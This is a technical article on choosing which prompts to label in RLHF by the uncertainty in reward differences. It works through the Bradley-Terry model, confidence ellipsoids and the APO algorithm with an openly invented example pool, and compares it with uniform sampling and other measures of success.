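# Choosing which prompts to label by uncertainty in reward differences: algorithms, guarantees and comparison with uniform sampling

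## The labelling problem and how success is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a good response. People find it far easier to say which of two responses they prefer than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each of these judgements is a label. Labels cost money, so a developer with a large stock of prompts has to choose which ones to have labelled. Active learning methods calculate which prompts to choose, typically picking those where current estimates leave the most uncertainty about which response is better.

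*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers. That model then writes pairs of responses to many prompts, labellers pick the better response in each pair, and a reward model learns to give the preferred responses higher scores. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The result is a policy, a rule that takes a prompt and gives a response. In this pipeline, labellers' preferences affect the policy only through the reward model.

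Prices per label vary a lot. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports paying $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes to label, and fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 per label by dividing what an earlier project paid crowdworkers by its number of samples. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a commercial data vendor at about $500,000. Labels work best on responses from the current model or a close relative of it, so stockpiling them doesn't help much.

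Banerjee and colleagues tested a cheaper alternative to human labelling, in which language models write the conversations and pick the winners for one to two cents per example. At every budget where they trained on both sources, the synthetic data matched or beat the human data. Human data overtook it only on helpfulness, at $13,000, for two of three models. A language model graded the results, but it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. These results weaken the case for rationing human labels on everyday tasks, but the case is stronger in areas like safety, health and science, where Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, expect expert feedback to be expensive.

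In much of the earlier theory, the learner, meaning the algorithm that spends the labelling budget, is given its prompts, but a developer can choose them. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, by Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, therefore lets the learner pick the prompt x and both responses, a and a′, in every round. The labeller returns y = 1 if they prefer a and y = 0 otherwise. After T rounds the budget is used up and the learner must output a policy π_T. Developers commonly use little of this freedom. They draw prompts uniformly at random from a pool, sample two responses to each, and send everything to labellers.

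### A pool of 10,000 prompts

The pool below and the arithmetic on it are invented for illustration. The pool holds 6,000 cooking questions, 3,999 travel questions, and one question about whether two medicines are safe together. Each prompt has two candidate responses. A feature map φ(x,a) turns a prompt x and a response a into d numbers. Here d = 2, and the numbers measure how detailed and how cautious the response is.

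| Prompt | Number | φ of better response | φ of worse response | Difference z | Reward difference | Chance the better one wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 6,000 | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.6, 0) | 1.2 | 77% |
| Travel | 3,999 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.1) | 1.1 | 75% |
| Medicines | 1 | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.8, 0.1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 | 77% |

The reward is a linear function, r\*(x,a) = φ(x,a)·θ\*, where the learner knows φ but not θ\*. In this pool θ\* = (2, 3), so people value both detail and caution, but caution somewhat more. For the medicines prompt, the short response with a warning is better than the long, confident one.

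For a real language model, one can get φ by removing the last layer and taking the output of the layer below. θ\* is then the weights of a new last layer. Liu and colleagues give the dimension of φ as 768 for the small version of GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Das and colleagues argue that assuming a linear reward is a mild restriction if one trains only the last layer, but they concede that in practice one also has to train the layers below it. φ then changes during training, whereas guarantees for linear rewards assume that it is fixed.

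The Bradley-Terry model connects rewards to labels. It gives the probability that a beats a′ as

P(a beats a′) = σ(r\*(x,a) − r\*(x,a′)) = σ(z·θ\*), with σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)),

where z = φ(x,a) − φ(x,a′) is the feature difference. A reward difference of 0 makes the label a coin flip, 1.2 gives the better response a 77% chance, and 4 gives it 98%. Labels are therefore noisy even when everyone shares the same reward, which the model assumes and which real labellers often violate. Adding 5 to the reward of both responses changes nothing, so comparisons can only ever reveal differences. And a label on a nearly certain pair teaches little, an effect that the constant κ measures in the theory.

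To estimate θ\*, the learner picks the θ that makes the observed labels most probable. This is maximum-likelihood estimation, and it amounts to minimising the logistic loss

L(θ) = −Σ [ y log σ(z·θ) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(z·θ)) ]

over all the labels so far. Statisticians will recognise logistic regression with z as the input.

Suppose the learner collects 100 labels on cooking prompts and the detailed response wins 77 of them. The loss is smallest where σ(0.6 θ₁) = 0.77, which gives θ₁ ≈ 2.0, very close to the true value. But the second coordinate of z is zero on every cooking prompt, so any value of θ₂ fits these labels equally well, and another 10,000 cooking labels would not change that. Travel prompts help only slightly, because even with θ₁ known exactly, an error of 0.1 in the travel reward difference becomes an error of 1 in θ₂. Only the medicines prompt has two responses that differ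 much in caution, and the learner may show that pair to several labellers.

Given an estimate θ̂, the greedy policy answers each prompt with the response that has the highest estimated reward: π_T(x) = argmax over a of φ(x,a)·θ̂. This policy is a simplified stand-in for PPO, which moves the language model towards high scores gradually and under a penalty.

### The worst prompt and the average prompt

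Most of the theory on choosing prompts judges the final policy by its worst-prompt suboptimality,

R(T) = max over x and a of { r\*(x,a) − r\*(x,π_T(x)) }.

Das and colleagues, Mehta and colleagues, and Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) all measure success by the largest gap, over the prompts in the pool, between the reward of the best response and the reward of the response the policy gives. Verma, Lin and colleagues replace the linear reward with a neural network in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*.

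Average suboptimality takes the same gap for each prompt and averages it over ρ, the distribution of prompts that the policy meets in use:

average suboptimality = E over x ~ ρ of [ max over a of r\*(x,a) − r\*(x,π_T(x)) ].

The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose the learner estimates θ̂ = (2, 1), which is correct about detail but too low on caution. Its estimated reward differences are 1.2 for cooking and 0.9 for travel, so it answers all 9,999 of those prompts correctly. For the medicines prompt the estimate is −1.2 + 0.8 = −0.4, so the policy gives the long confident response and loses 1.2. R(T) is therefore 1.2, the largest loss possible in this pool. If all prompts are equally common in use, average suboptimality is only 1.2/10,000 = 0.00012.

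More generally, with N equally common prompts, the average lies between R(T)/N and R(T). A small R(T) therefore guarantees a small average, but a small average guarantees little about the worst prompt, because R(T) can be up to N times larger. For this reason, Mehta and colleagues call their worst-case measure the stronger notion.

A stronger measure of success is not always more relevant. RLHF maximises an average over prompts, and a developer who cares only about that average has almost no reason to label the medicines question, while one who worries about a single dangerous answer has good reason to. But R(T) gives full weight to every prompt in the pool, including a garbled one that no user will ever send.

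Thin coverage can also hurt average performance if the neglected comparison affects common prompts. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao give an example in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), where the data contain only one label on a pair that matters. That label goes to the worse response a little over a quarter of the time, which can lead the greedy policy to choose wrongly, and the expected loss exceeds 0.1.

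### Regret while the labels come in

Work on dueling bandits, the branch of learning theory that deals with pairwise choices, often measures success differently, by penalizing the learner for every poor response it shows while learning. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) defines the loss in round t as the reward of the best response minus the average reward of the two responses shown. Cumulative regret is the sum of these losses over all T rounds.

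That makes sense when the person comparing the options is also affected by them. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) gives clinical trials as an example. A paid labeller, by contrast, is not harmed by reading a bad answer about medicines, and the label costs the same whichever responses appear. Dudík and colleagues had already distinguished the two situations in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), where the learner either explores freely and is judged on the policy it then produces, or is judged on every round.

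The two goals conflict. In the pool above, every cooking comparison adds 0.6 to the regret, half the gap between the responses. Comparing the best response with itself is the only choice that adds no regret, but then z = 0 and the label carries no information. A learner that keeps regret low must increasingly choose such comparisons, while one judged only on its final policy can keep asking about bad responses for as long as they are informative. For the same reason, Das and colleagues could not use existing lower bounds on regret and had to prove a new one for R(T).

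### Accuracy of the reward model

Nobody can compute R(T) for a real language model, because r\* is unknown. Experimenters often report the reward model's accuracy instead, which is the share of held-out pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines accuracy as agreement with the true reward about which response in a pair is better.

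The estimate θ̂ = (2, 1) ranks 99.99% of the pairs in the example pool correctly but still has the largest possible R(T). A test set of 2,000 prompts from the pool would have only a one-in-five chance of including the medicines question. If the test uses fresh human labels instead of true rankings, even θ\* would agree with only about 76% of them, because the labels are noisy.

Accuracy can also be far too pessimistic. A prompt with ten responses has 45 pairs. If a reward model ranks the best response first but reverses the order of the other nine, it ranks only 9 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 20%. The greedy policy still loses nothing, because it picks the best response.

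Experiments on language models also show a loose connection. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models by having each pick the best of 16 responses, and the quality of the picks correlated 0.87 with the models' benchmark scores. In PPO training, however, reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies, and performance dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models.

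Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied reward models that write out reasons before they choose. Two of them scored 74.1% and 74.7% on the same benchmark, but the policy trained on the first kept improving, while the policy trained on the second collapsed. Across their reward models, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the resulting policy. These correlations deserve some caution because all the accuracies on one of the three benchmarks fell between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a weak correlation likely.

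Part of the explanation is PPO rather than the labels. A greedy policy depends only on the order of the estimated rewards, whereas PPO and related algorithms also depend on how far apart the rewards are. Razin and colleagues prove that even with a perfectly accurate reward model, the policy can improve arbitrarily slowly if the model gives almost the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce.

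In the example pool, the greedy policy answers all 10,000 prompts correctly whenever its estimate has θ₁ > 0 and θ₂ > 0.75 θ₁. The estimate (0.5, 5) meets both conditions, although it puts the cooking difference at 0.3 and the medicines difference at 3.7, when both are 1.2. Das and colleagues point out more generally that a good reward function is sufficient for a good policy but "not at all necessary".

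Their proof begins from a short argument that identifies which errors count. Let a\* be the best response to a prompt, and let b be the one the policy gives. The policy chose b, so the estimated reward of a\* minus that of b is at most zero. Subtracting that quantity from the true difference can only make the result larger:

r\*(x,a\*) − r\*(x,b) ≤ [ r\*(x,a\*) − r\*(x,b) ] − [ r̂(x,a\*) − r̂(x,b) ].

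The right-hand side is the error in the estimated reward difference between the best response and the chosen one. Errors about the other responses to that prompt do not affect it. If every estimated reward difference in the pool is accurate to within 0.1, R(T) is at most 0.1. The best response is not known beforehand, so the learner needs a measure of how uncertain each difference still is.

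## Computing how uncertain a reward difference is

In the example pool, 100 labels on cooking prompts give a fairly good estimate of θ₁ but no information about θ₂. The uncertainty in a reward difference therefore depends on the direction of the feature difference z, and the shape of the logistic loss can be used to measure it. If the loss rises steeply as θ moves away from the estimate in some direction, only a small range of values in that direction fits the labels. The loss is flat along θ₂, so a wide range of θ₂ values fits them.

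### From the curvature of the loss to an interval

Differentiating the loss L(θ) gives Σ (σ(z·θ) − y) z, and differentiating again gives Σ σ′(z·θ) z zᵀ. Here σ′(w) = σ(w)(1 − σ(w)) is the slope of the logistic function, and z zᵀ is the d × d matrix with zᵢzⱼ in row i and column j. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix I gives the information matrix after t − 1 labels:

H_t(θ) = Σ σ′(z_s·θ) z_s z_sᵀ + λI, summed over s = 1, …, t − 1.

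The constant λ > 0 makes H_t invertible even if some directions have no labels yet.

At θ = θ\*, the weight σ′(z·θ\*) is the variance of the label. It is 0.25 for a reward difference of 0, 0.178 for a difference of 1.2 and 0.045 for a difference of 3. A label adds information only along its own z, and it adds less the more predictable it is. The 100 cooking labels add 100 × 0.178 × 0.6² = 6.4 to the top-left entry of H_t and nothing to the other entries.

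Near its minimum, the loss is roughly quadratic:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂_t) + ½ (θ − θ̂_t)ᵀ H_t (θ − θ̂_t).

The values of θ that fit the labels almost as well as θ̂_t therefore form an ellipsoid around θ̂_t, which is longer in directions where the labels give little information. If ‖v‖_M denotes √(vᵀMv), then θ\* lies in the ellipsoid of radius γ around θ̂_t exactly when ‖θ\* − θ̂_t‖_{H_t} ≤ γ. The same inequality means that θ̂_t lies in an ellipsoid of radius γ around θ\*.

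The learner needs a bound on the error in one reward difference, z·(θ\* − θ̂_t). Rewrite this as the product of H_t^(−1/2) z and H_t^(1/2)(θ\* − θ̂_t). The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that a product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so

|z·θ\* − z·θ̂_t| ≤ ‖θ\* − θ̂_t‖_{H_t} × ‖z‖_{H_t⁻¹} ≤ γ ‖z‖_{H_t⁻¹}.

The last factor, ‖z‖_{H_t⁻¹}, is the width of z. The true reward difference differs from the estimate by at most γ times this width. This step does not loosen the bound, because the largest value of z·θ over the ellipsoid is exactly the estimate plus the radius times the width, as Lee, Yun and Jun (2024) note in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*. At any given time γ is the same for all pairs, so a learner can rank prompts by width, as the selection rule of Das and colleagues does, without knowing γ.

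### The radius and self-concordance

Lemma 1 of Das and colleagues supplies a radius. It assumes that every feature vector φ(x,a) has length at most 1 and that θ\* has length at most S. It also assumes that the entries of θ\* sum to zero, a condition meant to make θ\* unique. With λ = 1/(4S²(2 + 2S)²), the lemma says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ\* − θ̂_t‖_{H_t(θ̂_t)} ≤ C S^(3/2) √(d log(St/d) + log(t/δ)),

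where C is a universal constant. The radius grows only logarithmically with the number of labels, while the width of a direction that keeps receiving labels shrinks like one over the square root of their number. The interval therefore shrinks too.

The proof starts from a result in *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (Lee, Yun and Jun, 2023). With high probability, the loss at θ\* exceeds the loss at the estimate θ̂_t by at most a known amount β_t² for all t simultaneously, even if the learner chooses its queries based on earlier labels. Turning this bound into an ellipsoid requires knowing how curved the loss is between θ̂_t and θ\*. The quadratic approximation ignores that the curvature changes between these points.

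Older proofs dealt with this by replacing every slope σ′ with its smallest possible value. Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* that these proofs also use the largest possible slope. No point has both slopes, so at least one of the two bounds is always loose.

Self-concordance gives a better bound. Differentiating σ′ gives σ″(w) = σ′(w)(1 − 2σ(w)), and since 1 − 2σ(w) lies between −1 and 1, |σ″| ≤ σ′. The values of the slope σ′ at two points therefore differ by at most a factor of e raised to the distance between them. For example, σ′(2) = 0.105 and σ′(3) = 0.045 differ by a factor of 2.3, and the limit is e ≈ 2.7. Bach used this kind of argument for logistic regression in *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression* (2009) to avoid relying on a lower bound for the slope, which may be tiny.

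To see what this buys, suppose that every z has length at most 1, and expand the loss around the estimate. Write e for θ\* − θ̂_t. Then, exactly,

L(θ\*) − L(θ̂_t) = ∇L(θ̂_t)·e + Σ c_s (z_s·e)²,

where c_s is half of an average of the slopes between z_s·θ̂_t and z_s·θ\*, weighted towards the estimate. The first term can't be negative, because θ̂_t minimises the loss over a convex set that contains θ\*. For the second, *Learning What to Recommend* (2026), a paper on logistic bandits, lists a consequence of self-concordance: c_s is at least σ′(z_s·θ̂_t)/(2 + |z_s·e|). As θ\* and θ̂_t both have length at most S, |z_s·e| is at most 2S. Putting these together,

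Σ σ′(z_s·θ̂_t)(z_s·e)² ≤ (2 + 2S)(L(θ\*) − L(θ̂_t)) ≤ (2 + 2S) β_t².

The λI term adds at most 4S²λ to the left-hand side. Replacing each slope with its smallest possible value would have given a factor that grows exponentially with S instead of the factor 2 + 2S.

Lee and colleagues obtained an ellipsoid of this kind in 2024, with explicit constants. Its squared radius is 2(1 + S)(4S²λ + β_t²), where their new β_t² depends on S only through a logarithm. If λ is small enough, the radius therefore grows like √S, ignoring logarithms, instead of the S^(3/2) in Lemma 1. Part of the difference arises because Das and colleagues expand the loss around θ\* and then have to carry the curvature over to θ̂_t, which introduces an extra power of S.

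Even the better radius is very conservative at small budgets. Take the example pool with S = 4, λ = 1/64 and a 5% chance of failure (this arithmetic is not from a paper). After 100 cooking labels, the radius is 14.2 and the width of the cooking comparison is 0.237, so the guaranteed interval for the reward difference is about 1.2 ± 3.4. The usual large-sample formula would give ± 0.46. The guaranteed interval excludes zero only after about 1,000 cooking labels, compared with about 15 for the usual formula. At realistic budgets, the ranking of prompts by width is useful, but the guaranteed intervals are too long to help much.

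The ellipsoid is this cautious partly because it covers all directions at all times and allows adaptive queries. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) uses an earlier result that covers a single direction and requires queries to be fixed before any labels arrive. Its radius is only 2.4 √(log(2(2 + m)/δ)), where m is the number of distinct comparisons, and the dimension d does not appear. But the result applies only once every comparison in the data has a very small width. To meet this condition in the example pool, a learner who labels just the cooking and medicines comparisons would need roughly 2,900 labels on each.

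Using an ellipsoid also loosens the bounds. In *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression*, Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026) prove, again for fixed queries, that with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss at θ\* after n labels exceeds the minimum by at most d log(en/d) + log(1/δ). This bound doesn't depend on S, so it holds however long θ\* is. But the set of parameters whose loss is within the bound may not look like an ellipsoid. If some θ predicts every label correctly, the loss keeps falling as that θ is scaled up, and the set is closer to a cone. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025), which allows adaptive queries, likewise attributes some of the larger factors in its bounds to the choice of simple ellipsoids. Ellipsoids are still used because they give a formula for the width, whereas a more complicated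 set would require solving an optimisation problem for every pair in the pool.

### The unweighted matrix and the size of κ

H_t is awkward to maintain. Its weights depend on θ̂_t, so each new estimate changes the weight of every earlier label, and the learner has to recompute the whole sum. A cheaper matrix leaves the weights out:

V_t = Σ z_s z_sᵀ + κλI.

Each new label adds one term to the matrix, so a standard formula can update the inverse in about d² operations instead of the d³ needed to invert from scratch. With d = 4,096, that is about 17 million operations instead of 69 billion.

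The constant κ measures how much one can lose by ignoring the weights. It is one divided by the smallest slope that any pair and any allowed parameter can produce:

κ = max over x, a, a′ and θ of 1/σ′(φ(x,a)·θ − φ(x,a′)·θ).

Because 1/σ′(w) = 2 + e^w + e^(−w), reward differences of up to M give κ = 2 + e^M + e^(−M), which is about 9.5 for M = 2 and about 22,000 for M = 10. Faury and colleagues give an example in which people click on an advert about once in a thousand times, which makes κ about 1,000.

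The maximum is over every θ that the learner's assumptions allow, so κ can be large even when the true differences are modest. In the example pool, the true differences are all about 1.2, where 1/σ′ is 5.6. But if the only assumption is that θ\* has length at most 4, differences of up to 4 are possible, and κ is about 57.

By definition every weight in H_t is at least 1/κ. Replacing each weight by 1/κ can only make the matrix smaller, so

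H_t ⪰ (1/κ) Σ z_s z_sᵀ + λI = V_t/κ,

where A ⪰ B means that vᵀAv ≥ vᵀBv for every vector v. This also explains why V_t contains κλ instead of λ. Inverting reverses the order, so the weighted width ‖z‖_{H_t⁻¹} is at most √κ times the unweighted width ‖z‖_{V_t⁻¹}. Das and colleagues use this inequality in their proof, and it is where the √κ in their guarantee comes from.

The weighted width is also at least twice the unweighted one, because no weight exceeds 1/4. With κ = 9.5, the ratio of the two widths therefore lies between 2 and 3.1 for every pair in the pool, and both matrices rank the pairs in nearly the same order. With κ = 22,000, the ratio can be anywhere from 2 to 148, and the rankings can differ greatly.

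In their language model experiments, Das and colleagues use V_t, with λI in place of κλI, and remark that changing the matrix doesn't affect their theoretical result. This is true of the worst-case bound, because the proof uses V_t anyway, but the two matrices may still lead to different choices of prompts.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose λ = 1, both matrices use plain λI, and we start with nine labels on the comparison z = (1,0).

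| Labels so far | Matrix | Width of (1,0) | Width of (0,1) | Width of (0.6,0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine on (1,0) | Unweighted | 0.316 | 1 | 0.822 |
| Ten on (1,0) | Unweighted | 0.302 | 1 | 0.820 |
| Nine on (1,0), one on (0,1) | Unweighted | 0.316 | 0.707 | 0.597 |
| Nine on (1,0), reward difference 0 | Weighted | 0.555 | 1 | 0.867 |
| Nine on (1,0), reward difference 3 | Weighted | 0.843 | 1 | 0.947 |

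After nine labels on (1,0), the unweighted matrix has 9 + 1 = 10 in its top-left corner and 1 in its bottom-right corner. The width of (1,0) is 1/√10 = 0.316, and the width of (0.6,0.8) is √(0.36/10 + 0.64/1) = 0.822. Most of the second width comes from (0,1), the direction with no labels. A tenth label on (1,0) would barely change the width of (0.6,0.8), while a single label on (0,1) would cut it to 0.597. The learner can reduce this width without labeling (0.6,0.8) itself because, under a linear reward, a label on one prompt gives information about every prompt whose z points partly the same way.

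Now suppose that the reward difference on (1,0) is 3. The better response wins 95% of the time, and each label has a weight of only 0.045. The nine labels together add 0.41 to the weighted information, less than half of what λ contributes before there are any labels. The width of (1,0) is then 1/√1.41 = 0.843. The weighted matrix therefore leaves much more uncertainty about this comparison than the unweighted matrix, under which it is nearly settled. That uncertainty is real for the size of the reward difference, since nine labels that nearly all agree can't distinguish a difference of 3 from one of 5. But the labels do make it fairly clear which response is better, and for a greedy policy that may be all that matters. Zhao and Jun object to selection by width because it ignores whether the interval excludes zero.

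### Noise that labels cannot remove

A label can be hard to predict for two reasons. The learner's estimate of θ\* may be too imprecise to predict the reward difference accurately, which more labels fix. Or the two responses may be almost equally good, so the label is close to a coin flip however much data the learner has. The first kind of uncertainty is called epistemic and the second aleatoric.

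The width measures only the first kind. For a comparison of length 1 between two equally good responses, with λ = 1, the weighted width after 1,000 labels is 1/√251 ≈ 0.063, so the learner can estimate that the difference is close to zero. It doesn't have to identify the better response, because picking the wrong one of two nearly equal responses loses almost no reward.

Many active learning methods instead score a query by the entropy of the predicted label, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first response wins. Entropy peaks at 1 bit when p = 0.5. The tie above scores about 1 bit both before its first label and after its thousandth. If the learner has no labels for the medicines question and its estimate is θ̂ = (2, 1), the estimated reward difference for that question is −0.4, so p = 0.40 and the entropy is 0.97 bits. A learner that follows entropy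 would therefore request a 1,001st label for the tie before a first label for the medicines question.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty by subtraction. They start from a probability distribution over the parameters that are still plausible and score a query by

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

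If every plausible θ gives p = 0.5, both terms are 1 bit and the score is zero. If half of the plausible parameters give p = 0.95 and the other half give p = 0.05, the average prediction is still 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the score is 0.71 bits. The score is high where plausible parameters disagree about the answer. Using the first term alone is harmless when all queries are equally noisy, as in many regression problems. But preference labels are noisiest near a tie, and Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which learners that use only the first term keep returning to such points.

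Some methods for language models still use the simpler kind of score. *CoAct* (2026), a paper on combining human and AI labels, uses two such methods from 2024 as baselines. One samples several responses to a prompt and estimates the entropy of the language model's output. The other takes the absolute difference between the estimated rewards of two responses. Neither score accounts for how many labels the estimate is based on, so a difference of 0.1 gets the same score after ten relevant labels as after ten thousand.

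It is hard to measure how much the distinction matters in practice, because normally nobody knows how much of the uncertainty is noise. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) avoided this problem by using an image-classification task built so that the exact epistemic uncertainty was available. With the same number of labels, choosing images by epistemic uncertainty raised accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing by entropy. It also reached an intermediate level of performance with 47.8% fewer labels. Real learners have to estimate epistemic uncertainty, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a developer should expect.

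In *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which infers rewards for language models with Bayesian methods, the two kinds of uncertainty did not always fall together as data accumulated. For pairs of texts, the median entropy fell from about 0.2 in the first round to almost zero by the third to fifth. For single texts that the model had to judge toxic or not, entropy stayed high throughout, although the plausible parameters hardly disagreed. Many of those texts were ambiguous, which more labels would not have changed.

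The width and the score of Houlsby and colleagues are close relatives. If the remaining uncertainty about θ\* is small and roughly Gaussian, with covariance H_t⁻¹, a short calculation (again not from any paper) puts their score, measured in natural units instead of bits, at about

½ σ′(z·θ̂_t) ‖z‖²_{H_t⁻¹}.

This is half the squared width times the weight of the next label. The weight matters for lopsided pairs. A large width shows that the learner is uncertain about a reward difference, but not that one more label on that pair would reduce the uncertainty much. In the two-dimensional example with a reward difference of 3, the weighted width of (1,0) is 0.843, and a tenth label would only reduce it to 0.830.

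## Querying the prompt with the widest interval

Active Preference Optimization (APO), the algorithm of Das and colleagues, spends every label on the pair of responses with the largest width anywhere in the pool. It starts with the estimate θ̂₁ = 0 and the matrix H₁ = λI. In each round t, APO does the following:

1. For every prompt, compute the width ‖φ(x,a) − φ(x,a′)‖_{H_t⁻¹} of every pair of responses and keep the widest pair.
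2. Compare these pairs across prompts and send the widest one to a labeller.
3. Add the label to the data and find the θ̂_{t+1} that minimises the logistic loss among all θ of length at most S.
4. Recompute the information matrix with the slopes at θ̂_{t+1}, which gives H_{t+1}.

After T rounds, APO averages its estimates into θ_T = (θ̂₁ + … + θ̂_T)/T. The final policy answers each prompt with the response that has the highest reward under θ_T.

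APO chooses both responses by the width of the interval for their reward difference. An earlier algorithm by Mehta and colleagues also chooses prompts by uncertainty, but it draws the second response at random. Das and colleagues consider this wasteful because a label depends on the difference between the two responses, so the second matters as much as the first. Checking every pair takes more computation, however. A prompt with 16 responses has 120 pairs, so a pool of 10,000 such prompts requires computing 1.2 million widths per round.

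### Three rounds by hand

This example, which no paper works through, uses one cooking prompt, one travel prompt and the medicines prompt from the example pool. The other 9,997 prompts make no difference here because their feature differences duplicate those of the cooking and travel prompts. With S = 4, the λ in Lemma 1 is 1/6,400.

| Round | Width, cooking | Width, travel | Width, medicines | APO queries | Winner | Next estimate |
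|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 33.0 | 80.0 | Medicines | Short warning | (−2.40, 3.20) |
| 2 | 38.5 | 30.4 | 7.5 | Cooking | Detailed recipe | (1.83, 3.56) |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 | Medicines | | |

Before any labels arrive, the width of z is its length divided by √λ, or 80 times its length. The medicines prompt has the longest z, so APO queries it first. Suppose the short warning wins, which has a 77% chance. With only one label, the loss keeps falling as θ grows in the direction of z, until θ reaches the maximum length of 4. The estimate is therefore 4 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−2.4, 3.2), which wrongly implies that people dislike detail.

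At this estimate the predicted reward difference is 4, where the slope σ′ is only 0.018. This slope is still over 100 times λ, so the interval width for the medicines prompt falls from 80 to 7.5. The other two widths barely change, and APO queries the cooking prompt next. If the detailed recipe wins, the new estimate is (1.83, 3.56), fairly close to the true (2, 3).

The medicines interval then narrows again, from 7.5 to 2.8, without a second label on that prompt. It narrows because the new estimate of the reward difference, 1.75 instead of 4, raises the slope for the first label from 0.018 to 0.126. The medicines interval is still the widest, so APO shows that pair to a second labeller.

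Labels affect which prompts APO queries only through these slopes. If the long, confident answer had won in round 1, the estimate would have been (2.4, −3.2), but the slope would have been the same and APO would still have queried the cooking prompt next. With the unweighted matrix V_t, the labels would not affect the queries.

Over many rounds, APO splits its labels about evenly between the medicines question and the cooking questions. It never queries travel, because the travel z is a mixture of the other two (0.79 times cooking plus 0.125 times medicines), so labels on those two keep its interval narrower than theirs. After 100 labels, the usual large-sample formula gives an interval of about ±0.66 for both the cooking and the medicines difference. Both true differences are 1.2, so an interval of this width is normally enough to tell which response is better.

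APO averages its estimates because the proof uses the average, but in this example the average θ_T does worse than the latest estimate. After three rounds it is the mean of (0, 0), (−2.40, 3.20) and (1.83, 3.56), which is (−0.19, 2.25). Its first coordinate is negative, so the policy gives the less detailed answer to all 6,000 cooking prompts. A policy based only on the latest estimate, (1.83, 3.56), would answer the whole pool correctly. One more round with a similar estimate would fix the average. APO computes θ̂_T, the last estimate in the average, before the last label arrives, so that label never affects the policy.

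### The guarantee for APO

Theorem 3 of Das and colleagues is an upper bound on the worst-prompt suboptimality R(T). It rests on these assumptions:

- θ\* and the feature vectors meet the conditions of Lemma 1, which limit their length.
- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the same θ\* for every labeller.
- The learner knows φ, and φ stays fixed while the labels come in.

With λ as in Lemma 1, there is a constant C such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

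R(T) ≤ C S^(3/2) √(d log(ST/d) + log(T/δ)) × √((κd/T) log(1 + T/(λκd))).

The factor before the multiplication sign is the radius of the ellipsoid from Lemma 1, and the factor after it bounds the average width of the pairs that APO queries. Ignoring logarithms and powers of S, the bound is Õ(d√(κ/T)), so it is proportional to the number of features, and halving it takes about four times as many labels.

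The bound doesn't include the number of prompts or the number of responses. A pool of 10 million prompts has the same guarantee as a pool of 10,000 if d, S and κ are the same, although a larger pool may contain more lopsided pairs and so have a larger κ. Running APO requires a value for S but not for κ.

Lemma 1 assumes that the entries of θ\* sum to zero, but its proof doesn't use this condition, so it doesn't matter that they sum to 2 + 3 = 5 in the example pool. Fixed features and linear rewards are much stronger assumptions. *ActiveDPO*, a paper on choosing labels for training without a separate reward model, calls linear rewards a restrictive assumption of existing selection methods.

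Das and colleagues argue that their approach also covers a simple version of such training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model directly on the labels. Instead of a learned reward, it uses the model's log-probability for a response minus the starting model's log-probability for the same response. If the model's log-probabilities are linear in known features, this implicit reward is also linear, apart from a shift. APO can then choose what to label for DPO in the same way. Real language models are not linear in fixed features, so the objection in *ActiveDPO* still applies.

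The main improvement over earlier guarantees is a weaker dependence on κ. According to Das and colleagues, the bound of Mehta and colleagues grows in proportion to κ, while the bound for APO grows with √κ. They also cite a 2023 algorithm by Zhan, Uehara and colleagues that needs on the order of κ²d²/ε² labels to find a policy within ε of the best. Setting APO's bound, Õ(d√(κ/T)), equal to ε gives about κd²/ε² labels. This is 57 times fewer for the example pool, where κ = 57, if we ignore constants, logarithms and differences in the set-up.

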